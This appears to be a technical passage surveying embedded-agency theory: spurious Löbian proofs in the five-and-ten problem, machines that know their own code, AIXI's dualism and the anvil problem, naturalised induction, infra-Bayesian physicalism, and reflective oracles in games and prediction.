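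1. Suppose that P has a proof within the agent's limit. The agent finds it, or another proof with x greater than y, and takes the $5.
2. The universe then outputs 5, so "A = 5 → U = 5" is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, so "A = 10" is false. In standard logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so "A = 10 → U = 0" is true.
4. Both halves of P are true. So if P has a proof, P is true.
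5. T can prove all this from the two source codes, so T ⊢ □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T ⊢ P.
6. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. For an agent with a limited search, □ must mean bounded provability, and the limit must be large enough for the bounded theorem to apply. An agent with a very small limit finds no proof and takes the $10, so in this case searching longer leads to a worse choice.

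Everything the agent has proved is true. T also proves "A = 10 → U = 10", which follows directly from the universe's code, and both conditionals about the $10 are true only because the agent doesn't take it. To choose well, the agent needs to know what would happen if it took the $10, and P doesn't contain that information.

Duclaux and colleagues proved that a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" will, with a large enough budget, defect against every program. A proof of the conditional makes the program defect, which makes "I cooperate" false and the conditional true. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. This kind of spurious proof is easy to overlook, and in 2022 Critch and two co-authors stated that the program would cooperate with one that always cooperates.

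### Attempts to repair the agent

The agent above treats its two options differently, since finding a proof can only make it take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that instead looks for any proof of what both actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and takes the action with the better proven outcome. It takes the $10 when the universe is simple, because "A = 5 → U = 5" and "A = 10 → U = 10" then have very short proofs. If someone replaces U with a complicated program that always gives the same result, the legitimate proof has to work through the complications, while the spurious proof can bypass them and may then be the shortest.

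Another idea is to make the agent uncertain about what it will do. Even without Löb's theorem, an agent that calculates probabilities has a problem if it is sure that it won't take the $10, because the expected value of taking it is then 0/0, which is undefined. A small chance of a hardware fault gives this expression a value, but not necessarily a sensible one. Suppose a robot would take the right path only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It predicts that going right would end badly, because a robot with damaged circuits would do other harmful things. It therefore keeps going left, even if the right path is better. An agent that is only 95 percent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can also still find the spurious proof for the case in which it does.

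The agent could also try each action at random now and then, which Demski and Garrabrant call epsilon-exploration. After enough similar games, it would learn that taking the $10 yields $10. But an agent that takes the $5 at random in one game out of a hundred loses 5 cents per game on average. The method also works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore, since otherwise it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about its normal choices. A diagonal construction can ensure this by making the agent act against its own prediction whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

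Even then, the agent learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A rare random theft might not affect the interview, because the interviewer can't foresee it or dismisses it as an anomaly. But an agent that learned from this that stealing pays, and made stealing its policy, would not get the job.

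From outside, the problem is easy, because we can replace the agent A with 5 or 10 and see what the universe U outputs. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this already separates the agent from the rest of the universe, which is most of the difficulty. An agent inside the universe has the code of one large system that includes itself, and would have to work out which part of that code is the agent.

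### Knowing which machine one is

The agent in the five-and-ten problem knows its own code, but philosophers have used Gödel's theorems to argue about whether a reasoner can have such knowledge. In 1961 J. R. Lucas argued that human minds are not machines, because for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, a human can recognise the truth of a sentence that the machine can't prove. Paul Benacerraf replied in 1967 that a person may be a machine without knowing which one. To find the unprovable sentence, a person needs to know the machine's program, and to recognise that the sentence is true, they need to know that the machine is consistent. A person who is a machine might lack this knowledge about themselves.

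William Reinhardt made the question precise in 1985. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) presents the setting as arithmetic with an added operator K, where Kφ means that the agent knows φ. The agent knows the axioms of arithmetic and all logical truths, and it knows whatever follows from what it knows. If it knows φ, it knows that it knows φ. Its knowledge is factive, meaning Kφ → φ holds for every φ, and the agent knows this too.

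Let W_e be the set of numbers that program e lists if it runs forever. For a formula φ(x), Reinhardt compared two claims:

- Knowing which program: there is an e such that K(for all x, Kφ(x) ↔ x is in W_e).
- Knowing only that there is one: K(there is an e such that for all x, Kφ(x) ↔ x is in W_e).

Reinhardt proved that an agent of this kind can't know which program it is. He conjectured that it can consistently know that it is some program, just as we can know that someone will win a lottery without knowing who. Timothy Carlson proved this conjecture in 2000.

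A version of the halting argument shows why knowing the program leads to a contradiction. Suppose the agent knows that program e lists exactly the programs that the agent knows to run forever. By the recursion theorem, there is a program d that watches e's list and halts if and only if its own index, d, appears there. The agent can prove that d runs forever by supposing that d halts. Then d is on the list, so the agent knows that d runs forever. Whatever the agent knows is true, so d runs forever, which contradicts the supposition. But once the agent knows that d runs forever, d appears on the list and halts, so what the agent knows is false.

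The argument fails if the agent doesn't know that whatever it knows is true. Alexander used this gap to construct a machine that knows its own code. The construction defines a set of axioms for each number n. The set includes arithmetic, the rules for K other than factivity, the claim that program n lists exactly what the agent knows, and the claim that the agent knows each of these axioms. A program can list all the consequences of such a set, and its index can be computed from n. By the recursion theorem, there is an n for which program n lists the consequences of the set for n. For this n, the claim about the agent's code is true, and so is everything else the machine knows, but the machine doesn't know that its knowledge is always true.

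A truthful machine of this kind can therefore know that it is truthful and has some code, or know exactly which code it has, but not both. Löb's theorem gives another way to see this. For a machine that knows its own code, "I know φ" (Kφ) means that a particular program lists φ, much as □φ means that φ has a proof. If the machine also knew Kφ → φ for every φ, it could use Löb's argument to derive every sentence, including false ones.

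These results assume an agent that knows every consequence of what it knows, which no physical agent does. A computer that stores its own code and a finite list of checked facts can also store the true sentence "every fact on this list is correct". Difficulty arises only if it extends that claim to everything it could ever derive.

A machine can know more about other machines than about itself. Alexander describes families of machines in which each one knows the exact code of every machine in the family and knows that the machines ranked below it are always truthful. The ranking can't loop or descend forever, so two machines in such a family can't each know that the other is truthful. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar difficulty, which they call the Löbian obstacle. An agent that wants to build a more capable successor can't consistently trust the reasoning of a system more powerful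 than itself.

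## Agents that are part of the world they model

A machine with access to its own code can still model its place in the world incorrectly. AIXI, the best-known formal theory of a general learning agent, describes an agent that is entirely outside the world it learns about. Theories of embedded agents mostly start from what AIXI leaves out, only part of which concerns computability.

### How AIXI chooses an action

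Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. At each step k, the agent sends out an action a_k, and its environment returns an observation o_k and a reward r_k. This continues until a final step m. AIXI's hypotheses about the environment are programs for a fixed universal machine, and Demski and Garrabrant give its rule for choosing an action as

a_k := arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

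The last sum covers every program q that outputs exactly the observations and rewards o_1 r_1 … o_m r_m when given the actions a_1 … a_m, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. Each program that fits the history has a weight that halves with each extra bit of length. The bracket adds up the rewards still to come. Each Σ averages over what the environment might return, and each max gives the value if AIXI takes the best action at that step.

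For example, suppose one step remains and only two programs fit the history so far, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are in the ratio 4 to 1. The shorter program gives a reward of 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and the longer one gives 0 for left and 3 for right. The expected reward is 4/5 × 1 = 0.8 for going left and 1/5 × 3 = 0.6 for going right, so AIXI goes left.

Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to a video game player named Alexei. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. His mind is large enough to hold every game he could be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. They call agents like this dualistic.

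### Too powerful for its own hypotheses

AIXI is uncomputable, because its formula requires finding every program that produces a given output, and no program can do that in general. The environments among its hypotheses are computable. If one of them contained an exact copy of AIXI, that program would work out AIXI's actions, and AIXI would be computable after all. So no hypothesis that AIXI holds contains AIXI. (The full theory also admits environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, but AIXI is too complex for that wider set as well.)

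The mismatch matters as soon as something in the world depends on what AIXI does. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that if one AIXI meets another, its environment contains an AIXI, so its hypotheses don't include the process that generates its observations. It then lacks what is called a grain of truth.

AIXI can still predict well without a grain of truth. If a program has a starting weight of 1/1,024, AIXI gives any series of observations at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the program gives it. AIXI's total log loss is therefore at most 10 bits more than the program's, however long the agent runs. MIRI cites this bound as a reason not to describe AIXI as assuming that the world is computable.

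Other guarantees fail, including the guarantee that the learner's beliefs will eventually settle. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 60 percent of the time or 40 percent, and the coin is in fact fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Whenever heads lead by ten, the learner is about 98 percent sure of the first hypothesis, and sooner or later tails will lead by ten and make it just as sure of the second. MIRI adds that the existing proofs that AIXI acts well, as opposed to predicting well, all assume a grain of truth.

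One possible repair to AIXI is to treat its actions as more data to explain. Joint AIXI does this by applying a single universal distribution to the whole sequence of actions and observations. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) test its predictor on a simple environment that returns each action bit as the next reward. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match the action. These sequences are uncomputable, and the proof lets an adversary choose them because joint AIXI's real actions come from outside its own hypotheses and are hard to analyze. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence itself. Rescaling the probabilities so that they always add up to 1 removes the failure, at least for deterministic environments.

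### A policy that nothing can alter

AIXI has another fault, which people often confuse with its excessive computing power. Its formula takes a maximum over actions at every future step, whatever has happened in between, so it treats the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions) as something the world cannot change.

A simple, computable agent can have the same fault. Suppose a computer in a steel box controls a robot arm in a warehouse. A heavy weight hangs over the box, and the arm can reach a lever that releases it. At each step the arm can pack a parcel, for a reward of 1, or pull the lever, which also opens a cupboard containing a prize worth 5. Ten steps remain. The computer's program considers a short list of hypotheses, one of which correctly describes how the arm, the lever and the weight respond to commands.

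The program plans as AIXI does. Packing parcels throughout earns 10. The program predicts that pulling the lever first will earn 14, with 5 from the prize and 9 from the parcels packed afterward, so it pulls the lever. The weight flattens the computer, and the robot earns 5. The program correctly predicted that the arm would be undamaged and could still carry out commands, but it wrongly predicted that it would send nine more.

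Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the point by predicting that AIXI and AIXItl will both eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens" (quoted in the Alignment Forum's entry *Anvil Problem*). AIXItl is a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to length l that take at most time t per step. Each step takes AIXItl roughly 2^l times as long as it allows each program, or about a million times as long if l is 20. So AIXItl also can't be one of the programs it considers, but only because of its resource limits.

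The argument does not fully support the prediction. AIXI's behavior depends on its starting weights, which depend on the choice of universal machine. Meulemans and colleagues describe a "dogmatic" choice under which the agent expects never to receive reward again if it departs from a certain policy. If that policy earns reasonable reward and never touches the anvil, AIXI will leave the anvil alone.

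A dualistic agent can also hold a substitute for the belief it lacks. "After the weight falls, the arm ignores all commands" is an ordinary hypothesis about the environment, and a program that believed it would leave the lever alone. But the program would have difficulty learning this hypothesis in time. It couldn't infer it from how arms and weights behave, since the arm would still obey commands, and it couldn't learn it from the weight falling, since that would destroy the program.

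An AIXItl agent might learn from the destruction of others. In the comments on Bensinger's *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), the reader matheist imagines several AIXItl machines that can observe one another's inputs. After an anvil turns one machine's inputs to garbage, the simplest explanation of all the data may be that every machine works in the same way, and the survivors would then avoid anvils. Another reader objects that the survivors have never observed an end to their own inputs. That is true, but learners routinely draw conclusions about themselves from similar cases. Whether these machines would do so depends on how short the common explanation is.

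A more direct remedy is to use rewards. *The Problem with AIXI* discusses Hutter's suggestion that a human supervisor reduce the agent's reward as it starts to lift the anvil. This could teach the agent to leave anvils alone, but it would still be certain that damage to its body can't corrupt its memories, so it would be unprepared for a danger the supervisor had not thought of, such as a leaking pipe above the computer. Bensinger accepts that some of AIXI's hypotheses are programs that halt, but says that such a program represents the end of everything, not a world that goes on without AIXI.

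Removing AIXI's excess computational power still leaves its policy fixed. Meulemans and colleagues use a relative of the reflective oracle to construct agents that include themselves in their hypotheses, but they explicitly set aside the possibility that the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy.

### What an embedded agent lacks

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to affect. They list four differences. An embedded agent

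- has no well-defined input and output channels,
- is smaller than its environment,
- can reason about itself and improve itself,
- consists of parts similar to those of its environment.

An embedded agent lacks clear input and output channels because of its physical make-up. AIXI's rule needs a function from actions to results, which a video game supplies by taking button presses and returning pictures. A real computer has cables for input and output, but its processor also warms the room, and a burglar can rewrite its disk without using the keyboard. No theorem about Turing machines implies or excludes such leaks, and good shielding can make them very small. It is also unclear, if two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, whether the program's "output" is the movement of one arm or of both. Even a single agent's action is a fact about its world, which gives rise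 to the five-and-ten problem.

An agent that is smaller than the world it models has limited resources for modelling it. A Bayesian reasoner starts with probabilities for all the ways the world might be and adjusts them as evidence comes in. A world of 30 bits has about a billion possible states, and an agent made of ten of those bits has no room to store a billion probabilities. A separate difficulty is that the agent cannot fit a full copy of itself in its own memory.

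Even an agent that stores the correct laws of physics may be unable to work out what they imply. Suppose a lamp shows the colour of the millionth cell in the centre column of Rule 30. An agent that knows this rule but has no time to run it can't say which colour its theory predicts, so when the lamp lights up it can't tell whether the result agrees with the theory. MIRI calls this ignorance logical uncertainty. No computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory, so extra memory and time would reduce the problem without removing it.

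Self-reasoning depends on both logic and resources. The main logical limit is the Löbian obstacle to trusting a more powerful successor. Resources matter because an agent with enough of them to foresee everything its successor would do would have little need for a cleverer one. An agent that does need one has to judge it in general terms, even though it has complete control over which successor it builds.

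Another fact about an agent's physical make-up is that it consists of ordinary parts. These parts can break, be replaced, or work against one another. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent with the goal of saving the world that sets up a subsystem to make money, but saving the world is not one of the subsystem's goals. They add that a broad enough search for solutions may produce such a subsystem by accident.

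AIXI has no parts, and Demski and Garrabrant describe it as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environment. That phrase combines computing power with material, but the two are separate, since the warehouse computer is an ordinary box of electronics and still plans as though it were outside the world.

Demski and Garrabrant stress that the four differences also depend on one another. An agent can improve itself because it has parts to change, and a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which make its input and output channels less well defined. In their informal survey, they conclude only that real agents don't satisfy the assumptions behind the standard theories of rational choice, so the guarantees in those theories don't cover them. It doesn't follow that an agent designed on those theories will do badly.

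### Agents as bits on the environment's tape

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the boundary between agent and environment in two stages. In the first, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment, but a separate device with unlimited computing power still runs the code. At each step the current program proposes a successor, and the environment determines which program the agent has next. For example, a weight falling on the agent could turn the proposed successor into a program that no longer works. These "space-embedded" agents show that an agent can also be uncomputable, as AIXI is, without sharing AIXI's other fault, a policy that the world cannot rewrite.

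In such a setting, no agent can match every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that gives that agent's program a reward of 0 at every step and gives every other program a reward of 1.

The second stage removes the separate device, so that the environment also does the agent's computing. Let π_t be the agent at step t, written as a string of bits, and let ρ(π_t | π_1 … π_{t−1}) be the probability that the environment produces π_t after the earlier strings. The value of a history is

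V(π_1 … π_{t−1}) = Σ_{π_t} ρ(π_t | π_1 … π_{t−1}) · [γ_t u(π_1 … π_t) + V(π_1 … π_t)]

where u measures how good the history is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the numbers γ_t determine how much each step counts. The best agent is the starting string π_1, of at most l bits, with the highest value. The limit l is necessary because the best string might otherwise be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret it as the number of bits that programmers are willing to write. The equation has no separate actions or observations, since anything the agent does or notices is a change in some bits.

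One can picture the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine reads and writes that tape like any other. Orseau and Ring also describe an agent in the Game of Life that starts as a square of cells containing a certain pattern, its "heart". The utility u is 1 as long as the heart survives. Moving patterns called gliders arrive from outside and can destroy it, so a good starting square avoids or blocks them. If l is 100, there are 2^100 possible 10-by-10 squares. On a finite board with known surroundings, one could in principle run all of them and see which heart lasts longest.

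This definition avoids self-reference because it scores each starting string by what would happen to it. A string that reasons badly about itself gets a lower score. But MIRI objects that the definition takes the viewpoint of a superintelligent designer outside the world, choosing an agent to put into it. It doesn't explain how the agent should form beliefs once it is there.

Self-reference arises again when agents reason about their own future versions. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares study self-modifying agents that do this using formal logic, in work announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2014). With one naive design, an agent can put off an important task forever. Suppose it has to press a button on some day, no matter which. Today it concludes that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it does nothing. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and so does every later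 one.

The most common complaint is that the theory assumes too little. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the extreme version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the theory makes no assumption about how the agent observes its environment, so it provides no way to calculate ρ from observations. Orseau and Ring themselves admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ".

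The complaint is fair as a comparison with AIXI, whose formula supplies both the starting probabilities and the rule for revising them. In the Game of Life, Orseau and Ring's equation has a definite answer, but nearly all the information in that answer comes from the known rule of the game. For our universe, someone could replace ρ with a universal distribution, but the probabilities would still be the designer's, and MIRI's objection would remain. The equation also doesn't determine where the agent ends. Once the cells of the starting square interact with their neighbours, π_t only describes whichever part of the board u measures.

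*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) makes the somewhat stronger assumption that the environment is itself a universal computer, which simulates the agent through its own changes of state. An agent's capabilities correspond to a finite string that records its input-output behaviour. The environment serves as the reference machine for measuring that string's complexity, so the complexity is relative to the world the agent lives in.

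### Linking sensations to physical states

Naturalised induction is the problem of learning a model of the world that includes the learner. The learner starts with what it senses, whereas a physical theory describes things like positions and voltages. According to MIRI, one could give the agent knowledge of itself from introspection, separate hypotheses about the universe, and a bridge hypothesis that connects the two. A robot's bridge hypothesis might be "I see blue whenever the third wire from this camera carries five volts".

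A physical hypothesis predicts an agent's sensations only when paired with a bridge. The hypothesis predicts the voltage, the bridge translates it into a sensation, and the agent adjusts the probability of the pair when the sensation arrives. The two identical robots with a shared floor plan are a simple case. They agree about the physics, and each assigns a probability of one half to each of two bridges, "my images come from the north camera" and "my images come from the south camera". Suppose the plan shows a sign only in the north room, and the robots' software reports a sign 90 percent of the time when there is one and 10 percent when there isn't. A robot whose software reports a sign should now be 90 percent sure that it is in the north room.

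AIXI's hypotheses contain half of a bridge. A program that models a whole universe must select which part of it to output as AIXI's next observation. But nothing in the program corresponds to AIXI's own computation, and the program receives AIXI's actions from outside. MIRI compares this to an environment with a slot that the agent fits into. A full bridge would fill the slot by identifying the agent's computation with the events in a particular steel box. The warehouse computer could then infer, without learning it from experience, that it will make no more choices once the weight has landed.

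The main difficulty is deciding which bridges to allow. An elaborate enough bridge can connect any sensations to any physical world, much as Putnam's mapping connects any program to a rock. The usual defence is to penalise length, as AIXI does. Suppose an agent has received 1,000 bits of sensation. One explanation uses 300 bits of physics and a 200-bit bridge. Another uses 5 bits of physics to describe an empty world and a 1,000-bit bridge that lists the sensations. The first is 505 bits shorter, so it receives far more weight. After only 100 bits of sensation, however, the empty world and its list would have needed only 105 bits, compared with 500 for the first explanation. The lengths also depend on the language used to write bridges. A language with short names for strange collections of particles would make strange bridges shorter and so give them more weight.

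MIRI is unsure whether the three-part structure is right, and notes that babies don't seem to learn this way. It also mentions an objection in the spirit of the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that each physical hypothesis describes the world from no particular viewpoint, which is an odd starting point for an agent that only ever sees the world from somewhere.

### Which computations the world is running

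Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021, replaces the question of where the agent is with the question of which computations the universe is running. The AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) presents it as an approach to naturalised induction. "Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent works with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, if it knows only that the chance of rain is between 20 and 60 percent, it keeps the whole range and judges each plan by its worst average result within it.

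Its hypotheses cover both the physical world and the outputs of programs. To see how they determine what the world is running, take a program that computes the millionth cell of Rule 30's centre column, and two hypotheses about a lamp:

| Program's output | Lamp, if wired to the program | Lamp, if always green |
|---|---|---|
| black | green | green |
| white | red | green |

Under the first hypothesis, the physical world would have been different if the program's output had been different, so the world is running the program. Under the second, the output could have been different and the world exactly the same, so the lamp is no evidence that anything is running the program. Kosoy's test depends on how the world would have differed if the program had produced another output, whereas Chalmers's account of implementation depends on how a system's parts would have behaved in other states.

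But the cell has only one colour, so one row of the table describes something mathematically impossible. A reasoner who knew every mathematical truth would delete that row, leaving only one row and nothing to compare it with. Every program would then count as running everywhere, as 2 + 2 arguably does. The theory therefore needs hypotheses that leave the output open and don't even assign a probability to each colour, which is why it uses sets of distributions.

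The agent applies the test to its own program, whose text it can obtain by the recursion theorem. It checks whether the universe runs this program and on which inputs. It doesn't need a bridge that singles out one physical object. In the example of the two robots, the universe runs the program twice, and the inputs differ once the robots' images differ. In the warehouse example, if the weight has fallen, the universe no longer runs the program's later steps, and the agent can take this into account when it considers the lever.

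The main objection to the original theory is that an extra running computation can never make an outcome worse by the agent's standards, a restriction that Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle. Such an agent could value a computation for its own sake, but it could not prefer that a simulation of someone in pain never run.

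## Formal agents that predict their own actions

No program among AIXI's hypotheses can contain AIXI, because the hypotheses are computable and AIXI is not. Giving the hypotheses more computing power does not by itself solve this problem. An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can write a question on a special tape and receive the answer in one step from an outside device, the oracle, however hard the question is. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem can predict every ordinary Turing machine, but Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that it can't in general predict other machines that use the same oracle. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes the same mismatch for every deterministic oracle. An ideal predictor for all the machines that use a given deterministic oracle needs a stronger oracle, and it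 can't predict all the machines that use that stronger one.

Fallenstein and colleagues escaped this regress by letting the oracle answer some questions at random.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

A probabilistic Turing machine can toss coins during its run, so it has a certain probability of outputting 1. The oracle takes a machine M and a fraction p, and answers the question "Does M output 1 with probability greater than p?" M may itself use the oracle. Suppose that M always halts with output 0 or 1, and let P(M) be its probability of outputting 1. The oracle is reflective if, for every such M and every p:

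- it answers "yes" whenever P(M) > p,
- it answers "no" whenever P(M) < p,
- it may answer either way, with any probabilities, when P(M) = p.

Each call is a separate random event, so the same question can get two different answers.

The oracle can avoid contradictions because it may return a random answer when the probability in question is exactly one half. By the recursion theorem, there is a machine M that queries the oracle about whether M outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Let r be the probability that the oracle returns "yes". The probability that M outputs 1 is then P(M) = 1 − r. If P(M) were above one half, the oracle would always return "yes", so r would be 1 and P(M) would be 0, a contradiction. If P(M) were below one half, the oracle would always return "no", so P(M) would be 1, again a contradiction. P(M) must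 therefore be exactly one half, which requires the oracle to return "yes" with probability one half, as it is allowed to do in this case.

If M queries the oracle about a probability of 0.3 instead, the same reasoning gives P(M) = 0.3, and the oracle answers "yes" 70 percent of the time. M has a fixed point, like the dimmer that responds to forecasts of its own brightness. M can determine the probability of each of its outputs, but not which output comes next.

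Some machines have several fixed points. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 otherwise. This probability can consistently be 0, 1/2 or 1. Many reflective oracles therefore exist, and they differ on cases like this one.

Proving that one oracle can be consistent about all machines at once is harder. The proof in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which is related to Brouwer's, to every question simultaneously. The paper's version also covers machines that may run forever. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise never halts, the oracle answers as if the machine's probability of outputting 1 were some fixed number between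 0.5 and 0.8. The oracle therefore doesn't reveal whether a machine halts.

A machine can estimate any other machine's output probability by binary search. It asks whether the probability is above one half, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above one quarter or three quarters, and so on. Ten questions narrow the range to less than a thousandth. It never runs the other machine, so two machines can estimate each other's output probabilities without an endless regress.

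### Players as ordinary parts of the world

Fallenstein and colleagues model the world as a program that contains the agent's program. Suppose the agent can take action 0 or action 1, and u(a) is the expected value, between 0 and 1, of what happens if it takes action a. Let E be a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

The probability that E outputs 1 is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is "yes". If action 0 pays $20, with a value of 0.8, and action 1 pays $15, with a value of 0.6, E outputs 1 with probability 0.4. The oracle therefore answers "no", and the agent takes the $20.

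The world program may contain other agents of the same kind, and it doesn't have to specify who the players are. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails; the first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Two deterministic players can't both predict each other, since whichever one was about to lose would switch. Agents with a reflective oracle each choose heads half the time. Such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. For every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is also a reflective oracle that leads the agents to play it.

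The construction assumes that someone else has already replaced the agent's output in the world program with 0 or with 1, so that the agent can calculate u(0) and u(1). The unsolved part of the five-and-ten problem was how the agent could make that replacement itself, and the oracle doesn't help with this.

### Beliefs that leave room for the believer

A learning agent also needs a grain of truth, meaning that its beliefs must give some probability to what the other agents actually do. This is hard to ensure when the others are also learning about it. Wyeth and colleagues give a small example that needs no oracle. Two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma forever, using a class of strategies that each cooperate until some round or until anyone defects, and then defect forever. A player who is sure that the opponent uses a strategy from this class can always find a best reply in the same class,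 such as defecting one round before the opponent probably will. Each player's beliefs can therefore contain a grain of truth. But the class covers only one known game and very few ways of playing it.

Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best replies of players who are uncertain which strategy in the class they face. If such players know the game and play it repeatedly, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. A similar result holds for players who don't know the game or, at first, that other players exist, provided they use Thompson sampling. In Thompson sampling, a player draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts on it for a while, and then draws again.

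In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young published an argument that seems to rule out such results. Adding a tiny random amount to each reward in Matching Pennies means the two actions almost never have exactly the same value. A rational player then has no reason to randomise, and a player who doesn't randomise is either unpredictable to the opponent or open to exploitation. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class contains only countably many games, so arbitrary real-valued changes to the rewards fall outside it. They add that the oracle's treatment of non-halting machines influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. This answers the objection mathematically, but the solution is fragile because no physical device could keep two values exactly equal.

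### What a real machine can approximate

A function is limit computable if a program can produce a series of approximations that converge to the right value, even if nobody can calculate how close each one is. The halting problem is limit computable. A program can display "never halts" while it runs a machine, and switch to "halts" if the machine stops. The display changes at most once and is eventually right in every case. But someone who reads "never halts" after a billion steps doesn't know whether it will change.

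Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein proved in 2016 that some reflective oracles are limit computable, and Wyeth and colleagues extended the proof to machines with more than two possible outputs. Other reflective oracles are not limit computable. An ordinary computer can therefore approximate an agent with a limit-computable reflective oracle, and the approximation improves the longer the computer runs. Wyeth and Hutter note that nobody has shown this for AIXI itself.

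A real machine can compute approximations to a reflective oracle, but not the oracle itself. Each approximation is an ordinary program, so the usual diagonal construction works against it. For example, we can build a machine that computes the thousandth approximation to the oracle's answer about what the machine will do, then does the opposite, so that approximation is wrong about it. Later approximations can be right about this machine, but each of them is wrong about some other machine.

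The results about games require separate agents to share one oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues also doubt that such agents would have any reason to do so. They find the assumption more natural for an agent that predicts itself, or perhaps for members of a common culture.

### Predicting actions and rewards together

Joint AIXI treats the agent's actions as random variables, following a suggestion in Hutter's overview *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. If an adversary chooses the actions, Joint AIXI's predictor can fail to learn that each reward equals the action before it.

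The failure is odd because the copying rule is so simple. AIXI scores a hypothesis only by how well it predicts observations and rewards. Joint AIXI also scores it by how well it predicts actions, so a hypothesis can gain weight by predicting actions well even if it predicts rewards badly. A combination of the predictor's own forecasts for actions and the copying rule for rewards should beat such a hypothesis, but it isn't among the hypotheses because those forecasts are only limit computable. The adversary uses the same forecasts to choose actions that repeatedly leave the predictor uncertain about the reward. As a result, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the whole run of correct rewards shrinks towards zero, while AIXI's stays above a fixed positive number.

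In deterministic environments, a normalised version of the predictor avoids this. The original predictor's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1, because some of its hypotheses stop producing output. If it assigns probability 0.6 to the next bit being 1 and 0.1 to it being 0, normalising divides both by their sum, 0.7, which gives about 0.86 and 0.14. Whether the normalised predictor also learns environments that involve chance is an open problem, but Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely.

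None of this shows that joint AIXI fails when it chooses its own actions. A proof would have to show that its pursuit of reward produces one of the bad sequences. In the copying environment, the best policy is to send 1 every time. If joint AIXI settled on that policy, its whole history would be computable and its predictor would learn it, but nobody has shown that it settles on this or any other policy.

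Kusum studies a version of Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI uses, in which the hypotheses are machines with a reflective oracle. The oracle allows the ideal predictor for this class of hypotheses to belong to the class itself, so other hypotheses can use its forecasts.

Kusum's main theorem is about rules that describe only part of what happens. Such a rule gives a computable lower and upper bound on the probability that the next bit is 1, and the bounds may depend on everything so far. Where the rule has nothing to contribute, the bounds are 0 and 1. Let d_t be the distance between the predictor's forecast at step t and the range the rule allows. If the data obey the rule, then

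2 · E[d_1² + d_2² + d_3² + …] ≤ (K + C) ln 2

where E is the average over what might happen, K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the bounds, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. Because the sum is finite, the forecasts almost surely get closer and closer to the allowed range.

The proof compares the predictor with a copy that makes the same forecasts, except that it moves any forecast outside the range to the nearest bound. On average, each correction gives the copy an advantage that grows with the size of the error. But the copy is one of the predictor's hypotheses, so its total advantage can't exceed a fixed amount, and the errors must approach zero. If K + C is 100 bits, the number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 will average at most about 3,470, however long the sequence is.

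The copying rule is a special case in which the lower and upper bounds are equal at every reward, and are 0 and 1 at every action. The reflective predictor therefore learns it on every sequence of actions, including the adversary's. It also learns rules that involve chance, but whether the normalised predictor does is still an open question. Kusum also constructs an ideal predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in the class.

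### Self-AIXI

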